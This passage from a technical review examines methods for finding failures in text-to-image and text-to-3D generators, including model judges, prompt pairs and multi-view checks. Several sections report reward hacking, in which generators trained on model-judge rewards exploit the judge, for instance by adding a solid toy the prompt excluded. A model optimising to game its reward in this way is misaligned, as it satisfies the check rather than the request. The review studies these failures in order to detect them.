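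FailureAtlas also calculates how many of the failing objects were rare, defining "rare" as below a certain fraction of the average frequency. A substantial share were, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because word frequencies are so uneven that most words are below average. If one object appeared in 9,100 captions and nine others in 100 each, the average would be 1,000 and nine of the ten objects would be below it, whether or not the generator could draw them. The share of rare objects among the failures is informative only when compared with the share among the successes.

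Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) support the link with a different method in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They used four generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, to make new images from the captions of 10,000 real images, then used a separate network to break all the images down into 32,000 recurring visual features. Features that were rare in the real images differed most in frequency between the two sets, and many of them were even rarer in the generated images. The method uses neither FailureAtlas's prompts nor its judge, so errors in those can't explain this result.

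However, a feature that occurs in only a few of the 10,000 images can seem much too rare or too common in the generated set by chance, so rare features would show larger differences even with a perfect generator. Chance alone wouldn't explain why all four generators left features out more than they exaggerated them.

Rarity also can't be the only cause. All four generators in this study were trained on LAION-5B, the larger collection that includes LAION-2B-en, yet they often had trouble with different features. Stable Diffusion 1.5's results correlated at 0.82 with those of its close relative, Stable Diffusion 2.1, but at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. All four also failed to reproduce plain white areas on documents, which can hardly be rare on the web. Chen and colleagues found failures for fairly frequent objects too, such as "badminton" and "sensor". For badminton,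 Stable Diffusion 1.5 often drew distorted rackets and shuttlecocks, which may be hard to draw.

It is also unclear how many examples of a concept a generator needs. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) estimates that "beaker" appears in about 52,000 LAION captions, or roughly one in 44,000, but Stable Diffusion still struggles to draw beakers. The paper suggests that this may be too few for such a large dataset, though 52,000 pictures would be plenty for a person learning what a beaker looks like.

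Many of the failures involve common words in an unusual combination, such as "a zebra sitting". According to *RADIANCE* (2026), a generator may have seen many dolphins and many thorns but almost no dolphins with thorns, so the usual appearance of a dolphin suppresses the unusual attribute. Counting single words can't detect this rarity, and a sample of one million captions is too small for counting combinations. A phrase that occurs in 1,000 of the two billion captions would be missing from such a sample about two times out of three.

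The examples from newer generators don't all fit this explanation either. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when the prompt asked for a pink one, but it could draw tomatoes in other unusual colors, such as purple. FLUX.1-dev often failed on "a gray camera", although gray cameras are common and the model consistently succeeded with other colors. The judge may have contributed to the gray camera failures if its alternatives included a similar color such as silver.

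A direct test would add training images for some of the failing combinations but not others, then compare the two groups after retraining. The extra images might not help, given the experiment with dogs chasing cats described above.

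## FineGRAIN, MT2IE and APT: models as judges of the images

Like FailureAtlas, the next three systems use models to judge the images, and each gives models more of the remaining work than the one before. In FineGRAIN, people choose the kinds of failure and write the prompts, while in MT2IE a model writes the prompts. APT also uses the verdicts to train the generator, so the judge's mistakes can affect both the next prompts and the generator.

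### FineGRAIN: people write the prompts and models judge the images

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) reversed MultiMon's division of labor. They sorted user complaints into 11 broad groups, divided these into 27 kinds of failure, and wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand for each kind. Five generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion XL, produced an image for every prompt, and a person marked whether each image showed the failure. Like MultiMon's list, theirs includes counting, negation and spatial relations, but it also includes distorted hands and garbled lettering, which a search of captions could hardly have found.

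The judge works in three steps. For the prompt "three dogs", the language model Llama 3 fills in a template for counting failures to produce the question "How many dogs are in this image?" Molmo, a vision-language model, then answers from the image. Finally, Llama 3 compares the answer with the prompt and gives a yes-or-no verdict, a score and a short explanation. Molmo usually doesn't receive the prompt, because for some kinds of failure it was more likely to approve the image when it had the prompt.

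VQAScore, a common automatic measure, shows the model the whole prompt and calculates how likely the model is to answer yes when asked whether the image matches. One test prompt describes a person hitting a drum with sand on it, so the sand should fly up. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5's image showed this, and FineGRAIN's judge accepted only that image. VQAScore gave it 0.909 but gave one of the wrong images 0.967.

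On average, the judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore. But people marked about 67% of all images as failures, so a judge that always reported failure would have done almost as well on the full set. Hayes and colleagues say they compared the two methods only on prompts where at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed. Failures are probably less common on those prompts, which would make 67.4% a better result. The appendix gives 76.5% for Molmo and similar figures for two other vision-language models.

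Hayes and colleagues say the judge performs almost as well as people on counting and long passages of text. But people had marked every image in these two categories as a failure, so the high agreement doesn't show that the judge can recognise a correct count. It's also unclear why the comparison includes these categories, since none of their prompts had a successful image.

The judge disagreed with people more than half the time on "surreal" images. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this category is less objective than the others, but its definition may also be a problem. The appendix describes the failure as adding bizarre elements that aren't in the prompt, yet the sample prompt is for a tarantula taking an exam. The question for Molmo is only whether the image has surreal elements, so a correct picture could easily count as a failure. Vision-language models also tended to overlook distorted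 bodies and sometimes explained them as optical illusions.

### Newer judges

More recent judges agree more closely with people on yes-or-no questions about an image. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of generators that work from several reference images, three commercial models agreed with the majority of five annotators on about 85% of 5,924 checks, and an open model agreed on 80%. *KnowVis* (2026) reports 91% to 92% agreement for repeat runs and alternative judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.75. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for chance agreement. A judge that always reported a failure would have a kappa of 0, however common failures were, so kappa is more informative than the percentages in FineGRAIN.

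A judge can also rank systems correctly while misjudging how good they are. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests the translation of text in images, two model judges put four systems in the same order as people did but scored them all slightly higher. This bias doesn't matter for choosing the best system, but it would hide some failures from a tester looking for them.

### MT2IE: the judge also writes the prompts

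Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, gave both jobs to one vision-language model, LLaVA 1.6. In their system, MT2IE, LLaVA writes a prompt, a generator draws it, and LLaVA scores the image with VQAScore. In the simpler mode, each new prompt adds an object, attribute or relation to the last one. In the adaptive mode, the change depends on the previous score:

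| Score of the last image | Next prompt |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Half as complex |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | One or two terms removed |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Same meaning in simpler words |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | One or two terms added |
| 0.8 or more | Two or more terms added |

In one run, the prompt grew from knives and forks on a table to a scene with flowers, fruit and a cat, and the third image scored 0.835. LLaVA then added a bird perched on the tablecloth to the prompt, and the score fell to 0.386. The prompts before and after this change are nearly a minimal pair like those FailureAtlas produces. But MT2IE generates only one image per prompt, so an unlucky seed could also explain the drop.

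The main aim of MT2IE is to rank generators cheaply. Chen, Ross and colleagues ranked eight generators with 20 prompts and compared the result with a ranking from GenAIBench, a benchmark of 1,600 prompts written by people. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of generators in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. Eight generators form 28 pairs, so we can convert tau into a number of pairs. The other methods in the table used 20 prompts drawn at random from GenAIBench:

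| Method | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order as in the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| MT2IE | 0.857 | 26 of 28 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.357 | 19 of 28 |
| VIEScore (another model judge) | 0.286 | 18 of 28 |
| VQAScore | −0.643 | 5 of 28 |

MT2IE's result is impressive for 80 times fewer prompts, although the paper averages the ranks over five runs with different prompts. The VQAScore result is hard to explain, because a random sample of the benchmark's own prompts should give a noisy version of the full ranking, not a nearly reversed one. If the minus sign is a mistake, simple sampling works much better than the paper suggests. The appendix gives −0.869 for the sampled prompts, which without the minus sign would be better than every MT2IE figure in the same table.

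The adaptive mode also seems less accurate than the simpler one. The appendix reports an average tau of 0.73 for the two modes with 20 prompts, so if the simpler mode scored 0.857, the adaptive mode scored about 0.60. One reason may be that each generator gets different prompts, so MT2IE has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It uses a measure of grammatical complexity, which correlated at only about −0.1 with the scores of 20,640 images.

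The full GenAIBench ranking also came from VQAScore, not from people, so these results show that 20 prompts can reproduce another automatic ranking. The evidence on human judgment comes from a separate test, in which LLaVA's scores correlated at 0.675 with people's ratings, compared with 0.287 for CLIP similarity and 0.669 for the best earlier method. The images in that test came from generators no newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose mistakes may be easier to notice than Flux's.

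### APT: using the failures to train the generator

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, used a similar loop to improve generators. GPT-4.1 first writes a fixed set of 2,609 test prompts, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gives each of them up to ten criteria, such as "exactly two puppies are present". Each round of training then has three steps:

1. The generator draws one image for each of 120 randomly chosen test prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini marks every criterion as met or not.
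2. GPT-5.4 reads the prompts and marks, looks for what the low-scoring prompts have in common, and writes 480 new training prompts. Most of these target weaknesses, and a few cover things the generator already does well.
3. The generator trains on the new prompts for 20 steps. The reward for each image is the share of criteria that GPT-4.1-mini marks as met.

Most of the generators went through 20 rounds. Like GPT-4 in MultiMon, GPT-5.4 works from text and doesn't see the images. Its instructions are to look for shared difficulties, such as counts, materials, left-right relations and lettering, rather than shared topics, and to return only the new prompts, without analysis. Unlike MultiMon, APT therefore doesn't give developers failure descriptions that they could read and test.

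Zhang and colleagues measured the gains on five automatic benchmarks, which they put on a common scale from 0 to 100 and averaged. They compared APT with the untrained generator and with training on a set of prompts that experts had put together for Lens, one of the generators:

| Generator | Before training | Experts' prompts | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 57.06 | 68.61 | 71.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 48.34 | 55.94 | 57.92 |
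| FLUX.1-dev | 47.11 | 52.32 | 57.81 |
| LongCat-Image | 55.92 | 64.05 | 67.72 |

Better lettering accounts for about 6 of the 14 points Lens gained. But Lens also improved on failures that matter for prompt pairs, with GenEval accuracy rising from 54.7% to 82.2% for counting and from 54.8% to 83.5% for position. GenEval checks images with object detectors rather than GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training, so these gains can't come only from exploiting that judge.

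The feedback seems to add little. When GPT-5.4 kept writing new prompts for Lens without a fresh diagnosis after each round, the average was 70.34 instead of 71.26. Replacing GPT-5.4 with other language models changed the result more, giving averages from 68.83 to 72.27. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on many prompts with checkable criteria, and the benefit of following the generator's changing weaknesses may be no larger than the variation between runs.

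Training also made the images less varied. Lens's diversity score fell from 0.257 to 0.174, and the experts' prompts caused a similar drop. Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings, so their results don't show whether people would prefer the new images.

### How the judge's mistakes can spread

In APT, GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes can affect both the choice of training prompts and the reward. Suppose a generator draws glass objects correctly 90% of the time, but the judge recognizes only 60% of the correct ones and rejects all the wrong ones. The measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If the generator gets counts right 60% of the time and the judge assesses them perfectly, glass looks like the greater weakness. The next round would then include more prompts about glass, and the reward would favor the kinds of glass the judge recognizes most easily. The FailureAtlas calculation has the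 same error, but in APT it can accumulate from round to round.

The choice of test prompts can also distort the loop. When Zhang and colleagues based the diagnosis of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's prompts, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 68% for position but fell from 56% to 36% for putting attributes on the right objects, and its overall GenEval score hardly changed. Both abilities improved when they used APT's own, broader test set.

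#### Errors that the judge doesn't notice

Models used as judges can miss visible distortions in images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing scoring models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly distorted image. A model was correct if it gave the clean image the higher score, and a tie counted as half. Accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.68, where guessing would give 0.50. Two models that check images against prompts gave both images the same score in about 70% of the pairs.

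Hong and colleagues also trained the generator Janus-Pro with several of these scores as rewards. Training on a score mostly raised that score and closely related ones, while other measures of quality fell. Bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and merged objects appeared with every reward. Their scoring models were mostly smaller than GPT-4.1-mini, so the exact figures may not apply to APT, but FineGRAIN's judges also had difficulty with distorted bodies.

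#### Prompts that become too similar

A model rewarded for finding failures may keep returning to the same one, so a rising failure rate can mean that the search has narrowed rather than improved. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, measured this for models that answer questions about images, not for generators. They trained one model to write questions that another would answer wrongly. When the reward depended only on valid questions and wrong answers, the failure rate reached 66.7%, but the question-writing model relied on a few templates such as "How many...". Adding a reward for variety lowered the failure rate to 47.6% and increased the number of skills tested from 108 to 126.

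The experiment doesn't directly show whether a writer drifts towards questions that the judge misreads. Jain and colleagues reduced this risk by training with one judge and measuring the results with another, Gemini 3 Flash. People agreed with Gemini on 80% of decisions about whether a question was valid and 75% about whether the answer was wrong, which leaves considerable room for a writer to find questions that only appear to cause failures.

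APT is partly protected against both problems. GPT-5.4 isn't trained to lower the generator's scores, it is instructed to aim for variety, and each diagnosis uses prompts from a fixed test set. But because the same judge scores every round, a misinterpretation it repeats would look like a persistent weakness of the generator.

#### Images that satisfy the judge but not people

The clearest evidence that training can exploit a judge comes from Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. One reward they tested closely resembles APT's. A language model turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the share that a vision-language model answers yes. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, it won only about 37% of comparisons with the untrained version, according to two model judges that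 had not supplied the reward. The trained model's images lost detail and sometimes left out the requested style or scenery.

Ban and colleagues then added a reward learned from about five million human votes. This helped, but the generator could still raise its score in unwanted ways. One prompt was for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also drew a solid toy horse on the table. This makes a toy easier for the judge to detect but contradicts the prompt. Rewards that reduce everything to a single score can fail similarly. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes generators that learned to produce bright, attractive images while ignoring details of the prompt.

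Penalizing additions that the prompt doesn't call for improved the results further. Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of their best version so far and found two recurring problems: unrequested garbled text, and photographic realism where the prompt asked for an illustration. They built a detector for each. Rewarding the generator for satisfying the detectors worked poorly and won 52.6% of comparisons, probably because it gave the generator another score to exploit. Using the detectors only to cancel part of an image's reward raised the win rate to 63.5%.

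The final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 points higher than the original in blind voting by people on a public leaderboard, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Training with model judges can therefore produce images that people prefer. But in this case people had supplied the votes, looked for the tricks and compared the final images, and APT includes none of these checks. APT's benchmarks also score most prompts separately, so they could miss the problem in SemVarBench's fine-tuning, where a generator improved on some sentences without getting better at distinguishing them from their rewordings.

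### Can a model tell whether two prompts call for the same picture?

A prompt pair is valid only if no picture could fit both prompts. A judge that checks an image against its prompt considers only that image, so it could make every such check correctly and still accept an invalid pair. For example, it could correctly approve a sharp photograph of a wind turbine for both "at rest" and "in motion" without considering whether the two prompts exclude each other.

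None of the three systems tests models on this second task. FineGRAIN and APT don't need to, because they use single prompts. MT2IE depends on it only when a score falls between 0.4 and 0.6, because LLaVA then has to rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning. Chen, Ross and colleagues report no check of these rewrites, and even an example in their instructions changes the meaning. It drops the word "wooden" from a lake scene with a "small wooden dock" and a "small wooden cabin", so a stone cabin would fit the second prompt but not the first.

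The closest test is SemVarBench's automatic filter, which Zhu and colleagues found too inaccurate to replace people. But that result is from 2024, and it doesn't give an error rate for deciding whether a pair is valid, because only one of the filter's 14 criteria was whether two sentences call for clearly different pictures.

More recently, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge from the text alone how much freedom a prompt leaves the generator. It agreed with people on 77.8% of 400 prompts when choosing between strict, neutral and open, and on 89.5% when it only had to separate strict prompts from the rest. So a current model can often tell how much a prompt leaves open, though this is only part of judging a pair.

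*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three model judges which of two images gave stronger evidence of a particular value. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, but most of the models did so for only 5. These judgments were about images, not prompts. If models also find differences between prompts where people see none, they will accept equivalent pairs that a tester needs to reject.

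Testers can partly turn the second task into the first by generating several images for each prompt and asking a judge whether any image fits both prompts. If the judge finds one and a person confirms it, the pair is invalid. If the judge finds none, the pair may still be invalid, because such an image may be possible even though the generator didn't produce it.

A direct test of models on this task would need many equivalent pairs. Only about 9% of the pairs in MultiMon's labelling study were equivalent, so a model that called every pair valid would be right about 91% of the time without rejecting any of the equivalent ones.

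## Failing prompt pairs in text-to-3D generation

Tong and colleagues also tried MultiMon's prompts on Shap-E, a text-to-3D system from 2023. Shap-E put eight chairs around a dining table instead of four, and produced a stop sign instead of a yield sign. These errors were hand-picked, like the images in the paper's figures, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. They also don't establish an erroneous agreement, which would require comparing each object with the one generated from the other prompt in the pair.

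3D systems at the time were generally bad at counting. He, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote new test prompts for *T³Bench* partly because existing prompts that involved counting led to poor scenes from every text-to-3D system.

### How a prompt error reaches the object

Shap-E was trained on a large collection of 3D objects and generates an object directly from text. If it confuses "four chairs" with "eight chairs", the mistake appears in the shape, and testers have no intermediate image to inspect. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Human-Aligned Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes Shap-E as fast but its results as cartoonish.

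DreamFusion, another early system, uses an image generator to make up for the shortage of 3D training data. It renders an unfinished object from some angle, uses the image generator to estimate how the picture should change to fit the prompt, adjusts the object, and repeats this from many angles. The image generator can misread the prompt at any of these steps. But He and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the quality of the image generator's own pictures and that of the 3D results, so many errors must arise in turning pictures into a consistent object.

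Several leading systems of 2025 and 2026 start from an image instead of text. In its notes on the generator TRELLIS, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Microsoft recommends making an image first because its text-conditioned models are "less creative and detailed due to data limitations". ComfyUI Wiki's *Microsoft Releases TRELLIS.2* (2025) describes the successor as an image-to-3D model, and *AssetGen* (2026) compares its system with leading rivals by giving each a single image.

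When a user asks such a pipeline for "a table with four chairs", an ordinary image generator first turns the prompt into a picture. If the picture has eight chairs, the reconstruction stage will build eight, since it normally receives no text. The failures described in earlier sections can therefore carry over to 3D, and a tester can find many of them by looking at the picture before building the object. Reconstruction can also add errors, for example by merging two chairs, and it has to fill in whatever the picture hides.

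The evidence that giving a generator a picture improves the match with the prompt is weak. *Eval3D* (Duggal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same prompts to compare two systems given a picture and text with two given only text. The text-match scores were 88.4% and 91.9% with a picture, and 80.5% and 90.2% without. *ManiTwin* (2026) reports much higher scores for image-to-3D than for text-to-3D, but the scores aren't comparable because it compares the object with the input picture in one case and with the input text in the other, and CLIP usually rates two images as more similar than an image and a text.

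Some systems use other methods. *Text-to-3D by Stitching a Multi-view Reconstruction Network to a Video Generator* (2025) connects a video generator to a network that reconstructs 3D scenes. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), models write code that builds the object, which could help with counting, as it does for images. *Text Image Conditioned 3D Generation* (2026) gives both text and a picture to a model that generates 3D directly, on the grounds that methods based on 2D image generators often produce inconsistent objects.

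### A difference that is hidden from the front

The prompts "a square tower with a clock on the front only" and "a square tower with a clock on the front and back" are an equivalent pair for an image generator, because a picture taken straight from the front fits both. The tester should discard the pair in that case. For a 3D generator the pair is valid, because the back of the tower either has a clock or doesn't, so no single object fits both prompts.

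The word "only" is essential. Without it, a tower with two clocks would fit both prompts, just as a brown dog fits "a dog".

A system that starts from a picture can fail this pair even if its image generator makes no mistake. The image generator may correctly draw the same front view for both prompts. The reconstruction stage then receives two matching pictures and no text, so it lacks the prompt's description of the back. It will probably build the same back twice, and one of the towers will be wrong. A system could avoid this by passing the text to the reconstruction stage or by drawing several views, as the text-to-3D system MVDream does.

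### Checking an object from several sides

People can rotate an object and look for the second clock. A model judge usually sees rendered pictures, and someone has to decide how to combine its answers. The right rule depends on the prompt:

- If the prompt asks for a feature, the feature has to appear in at least one view.
- If the prompt excludes a feature, it has to be absent from every view.
- If the prompt gives a number, the judge has to work out which objects in different views are the same.

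*3DCodeBench* scores how well an object matches the text by the average over all views and by the best view. Suppose an unwanted clock is visible in one of 12 views, and a view scores 1 without the clock and 0 with it. The average is 0.92 and the best score is 1, so neither makes the error obvious. The lowest score, 0, would reveal it.

Duggal and colleagues use a more careful rule. A language model turns the prompt into questions, and a vision-language model answers them for each of 12 views around the object. A question passes if, for at least one viewpoint, the answers for all neighboring views are correct. This allows for features visible only from one side, but a single lucky answer isn't enough to pass.

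The rule still fails for the tower. Suppose it has clocks on the front and back, the 12 views are 30 degrees apart, and the question is "How many clocks are there?" Five views show only the front clock, five show only the back clock, and the two side views show neither. No view shows both, so the tower would wrongly pass if the prompt asked for one clock and wrongly fail if it asked for two. *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts all the views into one image, so the judge can at least try to combine them.

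In tests with eight model judges, Zhao and colleagues found that six views, including one from above and one from below, worked about as well as 14. Color mattered more than the number of views. Judges that saw only the shape agreed less with people, although this may partly be because the people had judged objects in color.

A generated object can also have one property right and another wrong. Among the six text-to-3D systems that Duggal et al. compared, ProlificDreamer had the best text-match score, at 76.9%, but the worst score for consistent content across views. He et al. noticed that ProlificDreamer sometimes showed requested content only as surface texture, without matching shape. A count based on images could therefore accept four chairs that are only painted on a wall.

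### Repeated faces

Some text-to-3D systems produce animals with a second face on the back of the head. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. According to He and colleagues, it arises because the image generator that guides the process doesn't reliably draw the side or back of an object. It tends to draw the most typical view instead, so a pig may get a face on any side the camera views.

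A prompt pair usually won't reveal a fault that appears in both outputs. Suppose "a pig with a red scarf" and "a pig with a blue scarf" produce two pigs with the right scarves, but each pig has a second face. The generator has responded correctly to the edit, and the fault is in the pig, which both prompts share. A pair such as "a pig with one head" and "a pig with two heads" might expose the fault, but a search of photo captions is unlikely to suggest such a pair, because people seldom mention that a pig has one head.

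Automatic scores detect repeated faces only weakly. He et al. compared 30 pairs of objects made from the same prompts and with similar textures, where only one object in each pair had repeated faces. Their quality score, which combines 161 views, was only 4.45% lower for the faulty objects. Duggal et al. check for structural faults more directly, by predicting from one view what the others should look like. Their check agreed with people in 69.2% of comparisons, compared with 88.7% for their text-match score.

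He et al. report that MVDream largely solves the problem by generating several views together. But researchers are still working on it for systems like DreamFusion. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026) measures the problem on 124 prompts with four views per object, and notes that earlier research lacked a standard measure.

### What the benchmarks measure

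Several benchmarks include prompts with more than one object or attribute. *3DGen-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected expert votes on nine text-to-3D systems, and *Towards Fine-Grained Text-to-3D Quality Assessment* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of the output of ten. The table compares their designs with those of the evaluations already mentioned. The agreement figures use different measures, so they can't be compared.

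| Evaluation | Prompts | How the judge sees the object | Agreement with people on text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 300, a third with multiple objects | A model captions 12 views, and GPT-4 compares the merged caption with the prompt | Rank correlation of 0.78 |
| Wu and colleagues | Written by GPT-4V to suit the test | GPT-4V compares two objects, each from four or nine views | Kendall's tau of 0.82 for the ranking of systems |
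| Duggal and colleagues | 160, half with multiple objects | A model answers questions about 12 views | Same choice in 88.7% of comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues | 510, including 43 with exact numbers and 73 with spatial relations | A trained scoring model compares two objects, each from four views | 0.67, where constant 50:50 predictions would score 0.50 |
| Cui and colleagues | 360, covering 30 combinations of features | Three people rotate each object | The ratings are human |

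A judge that ranks systems well may still be unreliable on individual objects. In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4V ranked systems much as the experts did. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same method on individual comparisons, it scored only 0.59 for text match, although the sample was small. The second result is more relevant to a test with prompt pairs, which requires judging individual objects.

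Text-to-3D systems have improved a great deal, but multiple objects remain harder for them than single objects. In He and colleagues' tests, the best text-match score was 47.8 out of 100 for single objects and 28.5 for multiple objects. In the ratings by Cui and colleagues, Tripo AI-2.5 averaged 4.81 out of 5 for single objects and 4.33 for multiple objects, and Rodin Gen-1.5 averaged 4.73 and 4.59. DreamFusion, included for comparison, averaged below 3 on both. Match with the text was the weakest of the four broad qualities that people rated. These averages don't measure how often a system generates the number of objects requested, such as four chairs for the prompt "four chairs".

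Some scoring rules are also poorly suited to particular contrasts. The GPT-4 judge in *T³Bench* rates how much of the prompt the caption covers and is instructed not to penalize extra content, so an unwanted second clock would not lower the score.

The evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, one of the two most recent, gives more reason for caution. Trained labellers rotated 1,006 objects and marked nine defects separately, including missing parts, extra parts and a mismatch with the prompt. The best of 12 model judges did worse than trained people. Even two 3D artists who had written the labelling rules often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38 for missing parts and 0.32 for mismatches with the prompt. Most of the prompts were short descriptions of one thing, so they contain few of the contrasts that matter for prompt pairs.

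In *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, Lam, Li and Lyu (2026) examined how automatic methods score whole rooms. They kept 300 scenes from six generators fixed and changed only settings such as the camera, the lighting and the wording of the caption. For 18 of the 19 scoring methods, some change of settings put a different generator in first place. None of these reversals was statistically confirmed, so they may reflect small differences between generators as much as faulty scoring.

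In another test, more relevant to prompt pairs, Lam and colleagues moved and turned every object in a room at random while keeping the same set of objects. None of the scoring methods rated the original layout higher more than 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A tester can hardly rely on such a score to tell whether a lamp is to the left or right of a sofa. These particular generators output the position of every object, so it is better to count the chairs or compare positions from that data, without rendering a picture.

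### The missing study

None of these evaluations uses minimal prompt pairs, so there is no measured failure rate for such pairs in text-to-3D generation. He et al. removed prompts that were too similar to one another, which would exclude most minimal pairs.

The closest precedent is *Rel3D* (2020), which uses minimally contrasting 3D scenes to test whether models recognise spatial relations. Models trained on the contrasting scenes outperformed models trained on other scenes, with about a quarter as much data. *Rel3D* tests recognition rather than generation, but its scenes could supply contrasts for prompts.

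A suitable study could use 150 contrasting pairs, with 30 each for numbers, negation, attributes, spatial relations and details on a hidden side. It would also include 50 pairs of equivalent prompts as a control. Before generating anything, at least two people would decide whether one object could fit both prompts in each pair.

The study should include at least one system that builds objects directly from text and one that generates an image first. With four seeds per prompt, the 200 pairs would require 1,600 objects per system, or 3,200 for two systems. Having people rate that many is feasible, since Cui and colleagues had people rate 3,600 objects on 12 qualities each. With 150 contrasting pairs, the margin of error for a system's failure rate would be at most 8 percentage points. For one group of 30 pairs, it would be up to 18 points, so the study could detect only large differences between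 kinds of failure.

Labellers would rotate each object without knowing which prompt produced it, then choose whether it fits the first prompt, the second, both or neither. The "both" option means they wouldn't have to guess when an object fits either prompt. They would then compare the two objects from each pair to see whether the required difference is missing, and separately record repeated faces, merged parts and features that exist only as texture. The researchers should report how often the labellers agreed, given how much even the 3D artists disagreed.

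For the system that draws a picture first, the researchers would save the picture and have people label both it and the 3D object. If the picture already has eight chairs, the image generator made the mistake, but if the picture has four and the object has eight, the reconstruction stage did. If the picture is correct but can't show the back of the tower, the researchers could rerun the pair with a second picture of the back. If the towers then come out right, the missing view was the cause.
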